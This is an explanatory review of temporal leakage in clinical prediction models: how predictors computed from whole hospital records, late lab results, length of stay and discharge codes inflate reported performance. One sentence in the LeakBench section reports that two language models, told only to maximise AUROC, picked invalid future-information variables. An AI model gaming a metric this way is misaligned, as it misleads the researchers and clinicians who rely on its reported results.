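# Temporal leakage in prediction models built on longitudinal health records

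## The timeline of a clinical prediction

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that estimates, at a stated moment, how likely something is to happen to a patient afterwards, such as death before discharge or a bloodstream infection. Researchers usually build these models from longitudinal health records, the dated diagnoses, drugs, tests and notes that hospitals and clinics accumulate about each patient. They gather the records of past patients, whose outcomes they know, and fit the model to predict the outcome from earlier entries. A past patient's record runs to the end of the illness, but a current patient's record stops at the present. If researchers compute a predictor from the complete record, it can include events that happened after the moment of prediction, and the model then performs better in the study than it can in clinical use.

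Temporal leakage is the use, in training or testing a model, of information that became available only after the prediction time. It is widespread in at least one much-studied part of the literature. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 40% of the reviewed models that predicted outcomes within the same admission used diagnosis codes that coders finalise only after discharge. All of the reviewed models were built on MIMIC, a public, de-identified database of hospital and intensive care records from one Boston hospital.

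### Entries and their times

A hospital record extracted for research is a set of tables. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists typical tables for drugs, devices, diagnoses, measurements and notes. Staff type in some rows and bedside devices send others. Which rows exist depends on the patient's condition and on hospital procedure, because clinicians order the tests they think they need. In a clinical trial, by contrast, researchers specify the measurements beforehand.

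Most rows have a time, and some have several. For one laboratory test, a hospital may store the times of the order, the planned collection, the actual collection, the preliminary result and the validated result. Two kinds of time matter for prediction. The event time is when something happened to the patient. For a blood test, it is when a nurse drew the blood, because the result describes the patient's state at that moment. The availability time is when someone could first read the entry in the record system.

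In this invented example, doctors want to know, 24 hours after a patient is admitted, how likely she is to die in hospital. Her record eventually holds the entries below. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and vasopressors are drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure.

| Entry | Event time | Availability time |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate 1.8 mmol/L | hour 6 | hour 6 |
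| Lactate 2.1 mmol/L | hour 23 | hour 25 |
| Lactate 6.4 mmol/L | hour 60 | hour 60 |
| Vasopressors started | hour 62 | hour 62 |
| Palliative care consulted | hour 90 | hour 90 |
| Death | hour 100 | hour 100 |
| Diagnosis codes | the whole stay | day 12 |

At hour 24 the doctors have one lactate result, which is unremarkable, and the laboratory is still processing the second. A researcher who opens the same record a year later sees all seven rows.

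### Cutting a prediction task from the record

To turn such a record into an example for a model, the researcher first fixes the prediction time, the moment at which clinicians would use the model. Papers also call it the anchor, index date or time zero. In *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018) define it relative to a reference point, and insist that for testing a model this point must not depend on the outcome. Admission meets this condition. A hospital may also run the model repeatedly, say every 12 hours, so that each admission yields several examples. The usable entries then differ between examples. The invented patient's second lactate, for instance, can be used at hour 36 but not at hour 24.

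The observation window is the period, ending at the prediction time, from which predictors may be drawn. Sherman and colleagues used the preceding 12 hours and condensed them into 1,222 predictors, many of them minimum, mean and maximum values. With that window, the invented patient would have no lactate value at hour 24, because the first result is too old and the second has not arrived. A window that opens at admission would include the first result of 1.8.

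The prediction horizon comes next and is the period in which the outcome counts. It can be fixed, as in 30-day mortality, or vary with the length of stay, as in death before discharge. This choice determines the label, the yes-or-no answer that the model learns to predict. The invented patient's label is yes for death before discharge but no for death within a fixed 72-hour horizon, because that horizon ends at hour 96 and she dies four hours later.

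Some outcomes are harder to label than death because staff observe them only when they order a test. Sherman and colleagues had this problem with low blood potassium. When no result existed at the target time, they used the most recent earlier one. This is workable, but the earlier result may predate the prediction, in which case the label no longer describes a future outcome.

Some designs leave a gap between the end of the observation window and the start of the horizon. One reason is that a warning minutes before death gives staff little time to act. Albu and colleagues add that when the prediction time is very close to the event, strong predictors only reflect what the staff already know. A six-hour gap would start the invented patient's horizon at hour 30, and the researcher would have to decide how to handle patients who die before then. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive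 Care (PIC) Database* treats openly stating and enforcing time zero and the gap as a consistent marker of a good study.

### The rule

Every predictor must be a function only of entries whose availability time is at or before the prediction time, and the label must come from what happens afterwards. Let $R_i$ be all the entries in the record of patient $i$, let $a(r)$ be the availability time of entry $r$, and let $t$ be the prediction time. The usable part of the record is

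$$R_i(t) = \{\, r \in R_i : a(r) \le t \,\}$$

and the predictors are

$$x_i = \phi\big(R_i(t)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is any fixed recipe, such as "take the latest lactate" or "count the drugs". If the gap has length $g$ and the horizon length $h$, the label $y_i$ is 1 when the outcome's event time falls after $t+g$ and no later than $t+g+h$, and 0 otherwise.

*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting students' results from course software logs, states the condition on predictors in nearly this form and adds that the researcher must cut the record at $t$ before summarising it. A maximum or a count has no date of its own, so filtering afterwards cannot remove the entries from after $t$ that went into it.

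The student paper attaches a single time to each record, but a hospital record has both an event time and an availability time. The invented patient's second lactate, 2.1, was drawn at hour 23, so a filter on event time includes it in a prediction at hour 24. A filter on availability time, as the rule requires, excludes it, so at hour 24 she has one result, and 1.8 is both her latest and her highest lactate. Ramadan and colleagues accordingly advise developers to fix the prediction time in advance and to rely only on the time at which the record system stored each entry. Where that time is uncertain, developers can use a safety margin instead. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, an intensive care study, withheld all such blood results from the current hour and the hour before because staff might not have them yet.

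For outcomes, Albu and colleagues instead recommend the clinical time, such as the collection time of the sample when a laboratory value defines kidney injury. Suppose the outcome were a first lactate above 2.0. The invented patient reached it at hour 23, but her doctors learned of it at hour 25. If the label used the reporting time, a prediction made between those hours would count as foreseeing something that had already happened.

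The rule also applies to selecting patients. A researcher who selects "cardiac patients" by their discharge codes, or drops patients who later died, uses future information to choose the sample, even if every predictor was available at prediction time. Albu and colleagues advise defining the group by what is on record at the first prediction, such as the reason for admission or codes from earlier stays.

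Researchers break the rule with ordinary variables. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias in their predictors, mainly because models for use around catheter insertion or admission contained values that staff could determine only later. Seven final models included the number of days the catheter stayed in. In one of the underlying studies, that number was 21 for infected patients and 7 for the others, but at insertion it is zero for everybody.

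### Legitimate information

The general principle behind the rule comes from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2011). Rosset and Perlich had already met the problem in medical data. *Medical data mining* (2010), which they wrote with colleagues, describes how their team won two competitions in 2008, one of them on diagnosing pneumonia from hospital files, and has information leakage as one of its three main topics. The journal version of *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether a predictor is legitimate depends on the purpose of the model, so the researcher has to state that purpose before anyone can judge the predictor. A study of hospital billing could legitimately use the day-12 codes, but a forecast at hour 24 could not.

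A legitimate forecast must meet a "no time machine" requirement, meaning that no predictor may contain information that becomes available only after the time of prediction. As a safeguard, Kaufman and colleagues propose a "learn-predict separation," in which the model may learn from past cases with known outcomes, but that stage must be kept separate from the stage at which it predicts.

A predictor can be illegitimate even if it was available before the prediction, however. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a data set that combines one source of mostly positive cases with another of mostly negative cases, and numbers the patients source by source. If the mostly positive source comes first, a low patient number predicts the disease. The paper compares such leaks to accidental unblinding in a clinical trial.

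### How researchers score a model

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure when the outcome is rare. In the MIMIC data that Ramadan and colleagues analysed, 2.0% of admissions ended in death, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would be right 98% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose a model assigns risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients who died, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who survived. The model correctly orders five of the six possible pairs of one death and one survivor, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

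When a model makes several predictions per patient, the researcher must also state the unit over which the AUROC is calculated, such as patients or individual predictions. For repeated forecasts of death in hospital, Sherman and colleagues counted each patient once and treated the patient as flagged if any prediction exceeded the threshold.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives a hundred patients a risk of 20%, about twenty of them should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk in the example above changes the estimates but leaves the AUROC at 0.83. Both measures describe performance at the bedside only if the test patients' predictors follow the rule, because a model that uses a leak in the training set also scores better on a test set with the same leak.

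### Neighbouring faults

Terms for data leakage overlap, and "temporal leakage" has a second meaning. In Kapoor and Narayanan's classification, as summarised in *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024), it refers to a test set that contains data from before the training data. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, groups that fault with the use of future values as predictors, under the heading "look-ahead". The two mistakes are separate, since a study can split its patients correctly by calendar date and still give every one of them a predictor from after the prediction time.

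A different problem arises when the same patient appears in both the training and test data, for example because they were admitted twice. The model can then base its predictions on features that identify the patient rather than on signs of the illness. Putting all of a patient's records in the same set, as the intensive care study of blood results did, prevents this but not temporal leakage.

Predictors can also leak the label when their timing is correct, if they are the measurements that define it. Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, reviewed 19 studies and found that many used creatinine, the filtration rate estimated from it, or protein in the urine as predictors, although doctors use these measurements to diagnose the disease. They identified no temporal leakage, since most of the data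 recorded each patient only once. Average accuracy was 95.48% in the 14 studies with high leakage and 80.16% in the other five. Leakage cannot account for all of that difference, because eight of the 14 relied on one public data set of 400 patients. When Hossain and colleagues added the defining measurements to models that were otherwise free of leakage, accuracy rose by 1.25 to 7.5 percentage points. *Label leakage unmasked* describes the same problem in autism screening, where the questionnaire items that produce the label are also used as predictors.

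Finally, hospital practice changes over the years. Hospitals introduce software ward by ward and switch coding systems, and in 2020 they gained a code for COVID-19. A model trained on older records may therefore fail on new patients even if all its predictors were available when the prediction was made.

### When the full record is the right material

A researcher who wants to find past cases of shock should still use the whole record, including the later part. In the invented patient's file, the lactate of 6.4 and the vasopressors are the evidence to look for. Infection-control staff likewise review finished records each month to report hospital-acquired infections.

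A later prediction time also makes more of the record usable. A model that estimates readmission risk at discharge can use data from the whole stay, except codes that coders have not yet finalised. Researchers can use the final codes as history at the patient's next admission, but Ramadan and colleagues caution that they must still check that nobody edited the codes later in disputes with insurers.

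Labels by definition depend on entries made after the prediction time. Albu and colleagues therefore recommend extracting full admissions, with both the clinical time and the recording time of an entry where the two differ. The same extract can then supply both the labels and predictors limited to data available by the prediction time.

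## How whole-record summaries carry later events into the predictors

Most prediction models need one row per admission with a fixed set of columns, but a hospital record holds any number of dated rows. Researchers therefore aggregate the record, replacing a patient's many entries with a few summary numbers. In whole-record aggregation, they summarise every entry, including those recorded after the prediction time. This mistake is easy to make because the correct program needs an extra condition on time, and leaving it out produces no error message.

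### From many dated rows to one

Researchers usually build whole-record summaries from a long table in which each row has an admission number, a variable name, a value and a time. They group the rows by admission number and apply a function to each group, such as a maximum, a mean or a count, which returns one number per admission. They then join these numbers to the outcome, again by admission number, and fit the model.

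When the researcher groups and summarises the rows, the time column disappears, and every later step uses the summary table. The researcher can check that table for impossible values, split the patients into training and test sets and compare several models without seeing any sign of the leakage. A lactate of 6.4 is plausible for a patient in intensive care, and only its date would show that it was measured after the time of prediction.

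The invented patient's record gives these predictors:

| Predictor | At hour 24 | Over the whole stay |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lactate (mmol/L) | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Mean lactate (mmol/L) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Ever on vasopressors | no | yes |
| Number of lactate results | 1 | 3 |
| Length of stay | 24 hours so far | 100 hours |

A model trained on the right-hand column learns that patients with high lactate who needed vasopressors often die. That is true, but her doctors have only the values in the left-hand column at hour 24.

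Each whole-stay number mixes a legitimate part with a later part. Let $n_0$ be the number of lactate results available by the prediction time and $\bar v_0$ their mean, and let $n_1$ and $\bar v_1$ be the same quantities for the later results. The whole-stay mean is

$$\bar v = \frac{n_0 \bar v_0 + n_1 \bar v_1}{n_0 + n_1}$$

which for the invented patient is $(1 \times 1.8 + 2 \times 4.25)/3 \approx 3.4$. Anyone who has only the 3.4 cannot work back to the 1.8.

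### Extremes, flags and counts

As a record gets longer, its maximum can only rise and its minimum can only fall. Patients who die in hospital often deteriorate first, and tests from their last hours record this, so a whole-stay maximum tends to come from when they were sickest. Means shift in the same direction, though early normal results dilute the effect. The leakage comes from summarizing the whole stay, not from the summary functions themselves. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends computing the latest value, minimum, maximum, mean and slope over clinically meaningful windows rather than forcing every measurement onto an hourly grid.

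An "ever had" flag is the maximum of a series of zeros and ones, so once it switches on, it stays on. Flags for organ support and end-of-life consultations are strong predictors because staff turn to these when a patient is already very ill. Sometimes the outcome switches the flag on. One of the models for catheter-associated urinary infection, discussed below, used admission to intensive care as a predictor, but the infection may have been the reason for the admission.

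Measurement counts rise with time under observation and when staff are worried. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, tested a model that received only the hour of the stay and the number of recent measurements of each variable, not the results. It forecast sepsis 12 hours ahead with an AUROC of 0.761 in new patients, and adding the clinical values raised the AUROC by only 0.018. These counts covered the six hours before each prediction, so they contained no later information. A whole-stay count also includes tests done after the prediction, including any prompted by the patient's decline, and partly reflects how long the patient stayed.

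### Length of stay

Total length of stay is easy to overlook as a leak because the admissions table often lists it beside fixed attributes such as age and sex, but it is not known until the patient leaves or dies.

Automatic methods for choosing predictors readily select whole-record summaries, even when these include events after the prediction time. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) predicted death in hospital from 430,731 MIMIC admissions, using a prediction time of 24 hours. When they allowed whole-stay laboratory values, length of stay and procedures as predictors, AUROC rose by 0.07. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged patients really have the outcome, rose by 0.38. A standard selection procedure, which keeps adding whichever variable most improves the validation score, chose the invalid variables. In simulated data it chose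 them even when they had neutral or misleading names, since it uses only their values. Two current language models, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also chose invalid variables in all ten runs when told only to maximise AUROC. Neither did so in any of ten runs when the instructions fixed the prediction time at admission.

In one published model, researchers who were otherwise careful about time overlooked length of stay as a source of leakage. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) corrected their own earlier work on deaths after intensive care admission. They represent each stay as a graph, a network of nodes joined by edges. One node represents the visit, and others represent vital signs and laboratory tests. Each edge is a single measurement with its time and value. The prediction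 time is 48 hours after admission to intensive care, and the cohort is 31,142 first stays that lasted at least that long.

Every measurement in the graph came from the first 48 hours, but in the earlier version the visit node contained the total length of the intensive care stay, along with age and sex. The researchers could use timestamps to exclude late measurements, but the node features had no timestamps. The earlier network was also trained on a secondary task of predicting length of stay, which it had already received as an input. After an audit found the problem, Uddin and colleagues removed the length-of-stay feature and the secondary task, and stated that the new results supersede the old ones.

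| | Earlier version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Visit node | age, sex, total length of stay | age, sex |
| Secondary training task | predict length of stay | none |
| Test patients | 4,672, a random sample of the cohort | 3,038, from 2008–2016 |
| AUROC, graph model | 0.845 | 0.878 |
| AUROC, logistic regression | 0.769 | 0.870 |
| AUROC, gradient boosting | not tested | 0.890 |

The graph model's score rose after Uddin and colleagues removed length of stay, an illegitimate predictor, but they had also changed much else about the model, so the table does not show the size of the leak. The old network could identify a node's variable only by the range of its values, whereas the new one learns an identity for each variable and scales each one separately. When they removed length of stay from the older design, AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834 in one comparison and from 0.840 to 0.820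 in another. Another change was made at the same time, so the drop of about 0.02 is only a rough estimate of the leak's contribution.

The earlier paper's graph model had beaten logistic regression by 7.6 points of AUROC, but that regression used poorly constructed summaries and did not include length of stay. With better summaries, logistic regression came within 0.9 points of the corrected graph model on the internal test set, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, beat both. Most of the graph model's lost advantage therefore seems to have come from the weak comparator, and a little from the leak.

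Length of stay is a valid predictor when the prediction is made after the stay has ended. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* uses it to predict readmission within 72 hours of leaving intensive care, but leaves it out when predicting death using the first 24 hours of data. *Performance of in-hospital mortality prediction models for acute hospitalization* describes a Japanese model in which patients who stayed 30 days or more had 4.35 times the odds of death of those who stayed under ten days. That model is meant to compare hospitals' death rates, which involves only finished stays.

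### Catheter days and other total exposures

Total exposure is the time a patient spent with a device or on a drug, added up over the whole record. Its worst documented effects are in models for catheter-associated urinary infection. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* counts seven of these models that use catheter duration, but the number may be higher, because the review's table of predictors lists it for ten of the 13 reports.

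Suppose a patient develops an infection on day 8, stays in hospital for treatment and has the catheter removed on day 21. Her total is 21 catheter days, but only the first eight can have contributed to the infection, and the other 13 may partly be a result of it. The reviewers call this post-event accumulation. They found that infected patients had catheters for two to four times as long as uninfected patients, and they take this as confirmation that accumulation occurred.

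Longer total catheter durations among infected patients do not alone confirm leakage. Bacteria form a film on a catheter over time, so longer use raises the risk, and infected patients would probably show longer durations even if researchers stopped counting on the day of infection. The totals combine this effect with the days after the infection. A model meant for use at insertion can use neither part, because none of those days have happened yet.

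Some of the resulting estimates are extreme. In a model for neurological intensive care, a stay of more than 30 days multiplied the odds of infection by 272.2. The researchers had counted the stay over the same period in which they looked for infections. The training data also had only 17 infections, so the figure would have been unstable even without the leak. Another model, for patients with spinal cord injury, reached an AUROC of 0.993. In that study, 90.6% of infected patients and 31.5% of the others had a catheter for more than 30 days. The reviewers attributed the score to severe overfitting, since the study had 32 infections and ten candidate predictors, and the catheter variable inflated it further.

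The developers of one model in the review handled exposure correctly. They used 122,386 catheterisation episodes from Taiwan and designed the model to make a new prediction every day. The days a patient has already spent in hospital or with a catheter are legitimate predictors in this design, because staff know them each morning. The best AUROC was 0.788 in development and 0.758 at another hospital. Several of the leaking models scored higher, but the scores can't be compared directly because the patients and definitions of infection differed.

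### Filling gaps and scaling values

Leaks can also enter before any summarising, when researchers prepare the measurements. Hospital records have gaps, and many models need a value at every time step. At hour 36, the invented patient's latest lactate is 2.1, from hour 23, and the next result, 6.4, comes at hour 60. Drawing a straight line between the two gives 3.6 at hour 36, and copying the next value backwards gives 6.4. Either way, the model's input uses a result that her doctors did not yet have. Filling gaps with the patient's mean over the whole stay also brings later results into the predictors.

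*Bayesian Imputation with Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff* (2022) describes a trade-off in using later measurements to fill in missing values. They make the filled values less noisy, but they also bring future information into a test that is supposed to imitate forecasting. The paper balances the two by combining several estimates, each based on a different amount of future data. A model used at the bedside cannot use later measurements, because they do not exist when it runs.

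Safe methods fill gaps without using the patient's later values. The forecasting study *DRIFT* (2026) uses only earlier values from the same stay, or medians from the training patients when there are none. It also records which values were missing and the time since the last measurement. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) describes a more elaborate method on a five-minute grid. It carries the last value forward for about the usual interval between measurements in the training data, then moves it gradually towards the median of the patient's recent values. Before the first measurement, it assumes a normal value.

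Methods that use only past measurements can still inflate results through the patient-overlap fault described earlier, in which the same patient appears in both the training and the test data. When Hendel forecast sepsis, carrying values forward improved AUROC over raw values by 0.163 if each patient's hours were split between the two sets, but by only 0.046 if the test patients were new. The carried values repeat from hour to hour, which makes a patient easy to recognise.

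Scaling can be a less obvious source of leakage. Researchers often subtract a mean from each measurement and divide by the standard deviation to make variables in different units comparable. If they calculate the mean and standard deviation from the patient's whole stay, the scaled value of an early measurement depends on later ones. The invented patient's whole-stay mean is 3.4 and her standard deviation is 2.1, so her first lactate of 1.8 becomes about −0.8. The scaled value is negative because higher values came later. For a patient whose lactate started at 1.8 and then fell, it would be positive.

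Uddin and colleagues avoid this by scaling each variable by its mean and standard deviation across the training patients, and by expressing the time of each measurement as a fraction of the fixed 48-hour window. If they had divided by the total length of each stay instead, hour 24 would have become 0.24 for a patient who stayed 100 hours and 0.8 for one who stayed 30, and the time variable would have revealed when each patient was discharged or died.

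### Pooled patient vectors

Newer models often replace hand-made summaries with a neural network that reads the sequence of events and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The researchers then average these vectors into one for the patient. Averaging over all the events is whole-record aggregation, but the result is harder to inspect than a column named "maximum lactate" because no single number in the vector has an obvious clinical meaning.

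Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, measured the effect on predictions of death in hospital. They compared three patient summaries: the average of the network's vectors, the average of "sparse features" (which re-express each vector through a few active components out of 3,072), and a simple baseline that counted each kind of event. They computed each summary from the first 48 hours and again from the full record, in MIMIC and in eICU, a database of intensive care stays from 208 American hospitals.

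| Patient summary | MIMIC, 48 hours | MIMIC, full record | eICU, 48 hours | eICU, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network vectors | 0.914 | 0.975 | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| Sparse features | 0.836 | 0.997 | 0.871 | 0.998 |
| Event counts | 0.864 | 0.945 | 0.827 | 0.855 |

All six AUROCs were higher on the full record than at 48 hours, and the methods ranked differently. On the full record, sparse features were the best summary in both databases. At 48 hours they did worse than the network vectors, and in MIMIC they also did worse than simple event counts. Sainsbury and colleagues had suggested that sparse features favour distinct clinical events, and the end of a fatal stay contains some that strongly indicate death, such as an order for comfort care. Sainsbury and colleagues label the full-record figures as contaminated and report them only for transparency.

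Part of the increase may come from the entry for death itself. The researchers state that they left it out of the event counts, but they do not say whether they also left it out of the vectors and sparse features. If it remained there, the full-record score of 0.997 would partly reflect predictors that include the outcome itself.

Their network processes events in order, so the vector for an event at hour 6 depends only on that event and earlier ones. Some other networks process the sequence in both directions, so the vector for hour 6 also depends on events at hour 60, and averaging only the early vectors would not remove the leak.

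### The direction of the error

Whole-record summaries usually make a model look better than it is, but sometimes by too little to raise suspicion. Length of stay is the clearest example, because a short stay can end in recovery or in death. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis*, covering 150,342 admissions to five hospitals, reports a median stay of just over 50 hours for patients who left alive and about 90 hours for those who died. The difference is proportionally smaller among ventilated MIMIC patients, for whom *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Mechanically Ventilated Patients* reports medians of 9.2 days for survivors and 11.1 for those who died, with wide overlap.

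Uddin and colleagues excluded 34,224 patients whose stays were shorter than 48 hours. Of these, 31,292 left intensive care early and survived to discharge, 1,994 died there within the 48 hours, and 926 died later in hospital. Mortality was about 8.5% after short stays and 13.4% after longer ones, a modest difference given that the time of death determines length of stay for some patients.

A simple check of length of stay against death could therefore find little association. Length of stay becomes more informative in combination with other variables, such as severity. A short stay often means an early death after a very severe admission but nearly always means discharge after a mild one. A logistic regression that gives length of stay a single coefficient averages these opposite meanings, whereas a decision tree can first separate severe from mild cases and then use length of stay differently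 in each group. Flexible models can gain more from the leak than simple ones, and a researcher may mistake the gain for evidence of a better method.

Deterioration raises the highest lactate recorded during the stay in patients who die, but a longer stay can also raise it, because more tests give more chances of a high result. If survivors stay much longer than patients who die, the two effects partly cancel, and the whole-stay maximum may separate the groups less well than the researcher expects.

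When models trained on whole-record summaries are used at the bedside, they tend to predict risks that are too low. Uddin and colleagues make their predictions at 48 hours, when every patient's stay so far is exactly 48 hours. If a hospital had entered that number into the earlier model, the model would have treated every patient as having the shortest stay in the training data, where longer stays were associated with death. A catheter model applied at insertion likewise puts every patient in the lowest risk category for catheter days.

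## Codes, results and notes that become available late

A researcher who cuts the record at the prediction time before summarising it must still choose which timestamp to cut on. Cutting on the event time lets in entries that nobody could yet read, such as the invented patient's second lactate result. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) lists three kinds of entry that leak this way: laboratory results not yet reported, notes that clinicians write afterwards, and discharge codes. These entries become available minutes to weeks after the event.

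### A blood test

MIMIC's *labevents* table records two times for each blood test. According to its documentation, "charttime" is usually when staff took the specimen, and "storetime" is when care providers could have seen the result. Researchers can easily mistake "charttime" for when the result entered the chart.

*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that keeps both times when it converts hospital records into research formats. One example patient from MIMIC gave blood for thyroid hormone and vitamin B12 tests 40.1 hours after admission, and the results arrived at 48.1 hours. For a prediction at hour 44, a filter on charttime includes both results and a filter on storetime excludes them. Another patient, who stayed for 84 days, had a lung-washing sample taken at hour 554, but the result has a storetime of hour 2,013, two months later. The laboratory may have issued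 preliminary findings long before that, in which case a filter on storetime discards something the doctors already knew. This loses information but does not inflate the model's measured performance.

Bedside measurements also become available late, but the delays are shorter. In an example from the MIMIC documentation, a nurse charts a heart rate for 04:00 but validates it at 04:40. An entry can also be validated before its charted time, because staff round to the hour. For example, a coma score charted for 04:00 may come from an assessment at 03:50. Yang and colleagues therefore use an entry only if both its event time and its availability time are at or before the prediction time.

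Their rule needs an availability time, and many data sets lack one. In a public sample of 100 MIMIC patients, Yang and colleagues found that availability was later than the event for 71% of timed entries. Two published conversions of the same sample had dropped the availability times, and OMOP, a common format for sharing hospital data, has no field for them. Where the source has no availability time, their software substitutes the event time and marks the entry. It did so for 11.3% of timed entries in MIMIC, 51.0% in an extract from Johns Hopkins and 99.8% in one from the University of Colorado. Filtering the Colorado data by availability is therefore almost the same as filtering it by event time.

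The effect on a model depends on what the late entries contain. *EarlyDx* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models name an emergency patient's diagnoses from what is on record when doctors decide to admit. Its main version filters on charttime, so it includes the report of any scan done before the decision, even if the radiologist finalised the report later. A second version filters on storetime, which removed 19.3% of the radiology reports but only 2.7% of the laboratory results. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.546 to 0.512. Radiology reports often name a diagnosis, so a few late reports can matter more than many late blood counts.

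By contrast, *TWICE* (2026), which presents a model that forecasts the course of intensive care patients, reports that correcting note times had little effect on a simple baseline. In its data, 10.15% of notes were created after their listed time of service. Moving every note to the time its author first filed it lowered the baseline's mean AUROC across 44 prediction tasks from 0.8444 to 0.8434, no more than the difference between two training runs. But the baseline received only the type of each note and none of its text, so the test could not measure the effect of using note text before it was available.

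### A diagnosis code

A diagnosis code takes much longer to appear. Doctors record their findings in notes during the stay. After discharge, coders translate the notes into International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, mainly so that the hospital can bill for the stay. The documentation of MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* table describes trained staff assigning codes from signed notes. If the notes are unclear, the coder asks the clinician. Banner Health, an American hospital group, allows up to seven days after discharge for the discharge summary and up to seven days for a reply to a coder's question. A code can therefore become final two weeks after discharge, even before any dispute with an insurer.

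Each diagnosis code applies to the admission as a whole. MIMIC's table records the patient, the admission, the code's position in the list, the code and the ICD version, but not the time. A researcher who joins this table to hourly data by admission number therefore attaches the complete final list of codes to every hour of the stay. The list may also misrepresent the illness. Albu and colleagues point out that hospitals undercode and upcode, and that a code may represent a diagnosis that doctors considered and later rejected.

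Converting the data can worsen leakage by assigning dates to the codes. reprodICU is a project that puts several intensive care databases into one format, and its working notes, *WIP OMOP CDM v5.4 FORMAT*, describe assigning MIMIC's hospital diagnoses to the end of each intensive care stay. Suppose a patient leaves intensive care on day 3, develops pneumonia on the ward on day 6 and returns to intensive care. The converted record has a pneumonia code dated day 3, so filtering by date will not remove it from a prediction made on day 4. Dating the codes to admission is even worse. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, it raised the AUROC of death predictions made six hours after admission from 0.829 to 0.965.

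When it is unclear when a code became available, careful developers assume the latest plausible date or omit the code. *TWICE* dates codes at discharge, so that no earlier prediction can use them. Uddin and colleagues left codes out of their 48-hour model because they could not verify that any were available by then.

### Present-on-admission flags

American hospitals also flag whether a patient already had each billed diagnosis on arrival. Ramadan and colleagues object to using these present-on-admission flags to choose which codes to keep, because the flags are themselves a product of billing. They cite federal guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, under which coders assign the flag after the code.

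The present-on-admission flag concerns when a disease began, but whether a diagnosis is a legitimate predictor depends on when somebody recorded it. Ramadan and colleagues describe an imaginary patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is later diagnosed with appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. Her appendix was probably inflamed when she arrived, so the coder would flag appendicitis as present on admission, although the only diagnosis on record that day was abdominal pain. Keeping only the flagged diagnoses would remove the cardiac arrest, which is an obvious leak, but leave in the appendicitis, which is much harder to spot.

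### Predicting death from codes alone

Ramadan and colleagues trained models on codes alone to test how much the codes reveal. They used 422,534 MIMIC admissions of 180,640 patients, and 8,417 of those admissions ended in death in hospital. They trained on the earliest 70% of admissions, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the last 20%, and they removed training patients from the tuning and test sets. American hospitals changed coding systems in October 2015, so the researchers translated the newer codes into the older system.

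All three types of model ranked patients almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for gradient boosting and 0.971 for a random forest. Ramadan and colleagues note that these scores exceed those of published models that also used vital signs, laboratory values and drugs from the same database.

The reason is visible in the leading codes. In the logistic regression, each code has an odds ratio, the factor by which the predicted odds of death change when that code is on the list and the other codes stay the same.

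| Diagnosis code | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29–5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160–302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13–948 |
| Palliative care encounter | 98 | 83–116 |

Brain death is a form of the outcome, but its wide interval suggests that few patients had the code, so it cannot account for much of the AUROC. The palliative care code has a narrow interval and ranked first in the random forest and fourth in gradient boosting. The code for a do-not-resuscitate order ranked second in the random forest and first in gradient boosting. These two codes record decisions that doctors and families usually make once death is likely, and they would remain predictors if "brain death" were deleted.

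The code for a scratch on the cornea ranked 17th in importance in the gradient boosting model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that staff document such minor injuries when a patient has nothing worse, so the code indicates a low risk. If they are right, how long the final list of codes is and how minor its entries are would also be informative about risk, and removing only the codes that sound fatal would not prevent leakage.

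For the second part of the study, Ramadan and colleagues searched in November 2024 for prediction studies that used MIMIC and reviewed the 100 with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as predictors. The documentation of both MIMIC versions in the review warns against doing so. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the practice is at least as common in studies on private hospital data, where outsiders can check less, but their sample included none.

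### What the design can and cannot establish

The AUROC of 0.97 shows that the final codes nearly reveal the outcome. It does not measure how much a typical model gains from them, because Ramadan and colleagues did not train a second model for comparison on the same admissions, using only the codes that doctors could have known in time.

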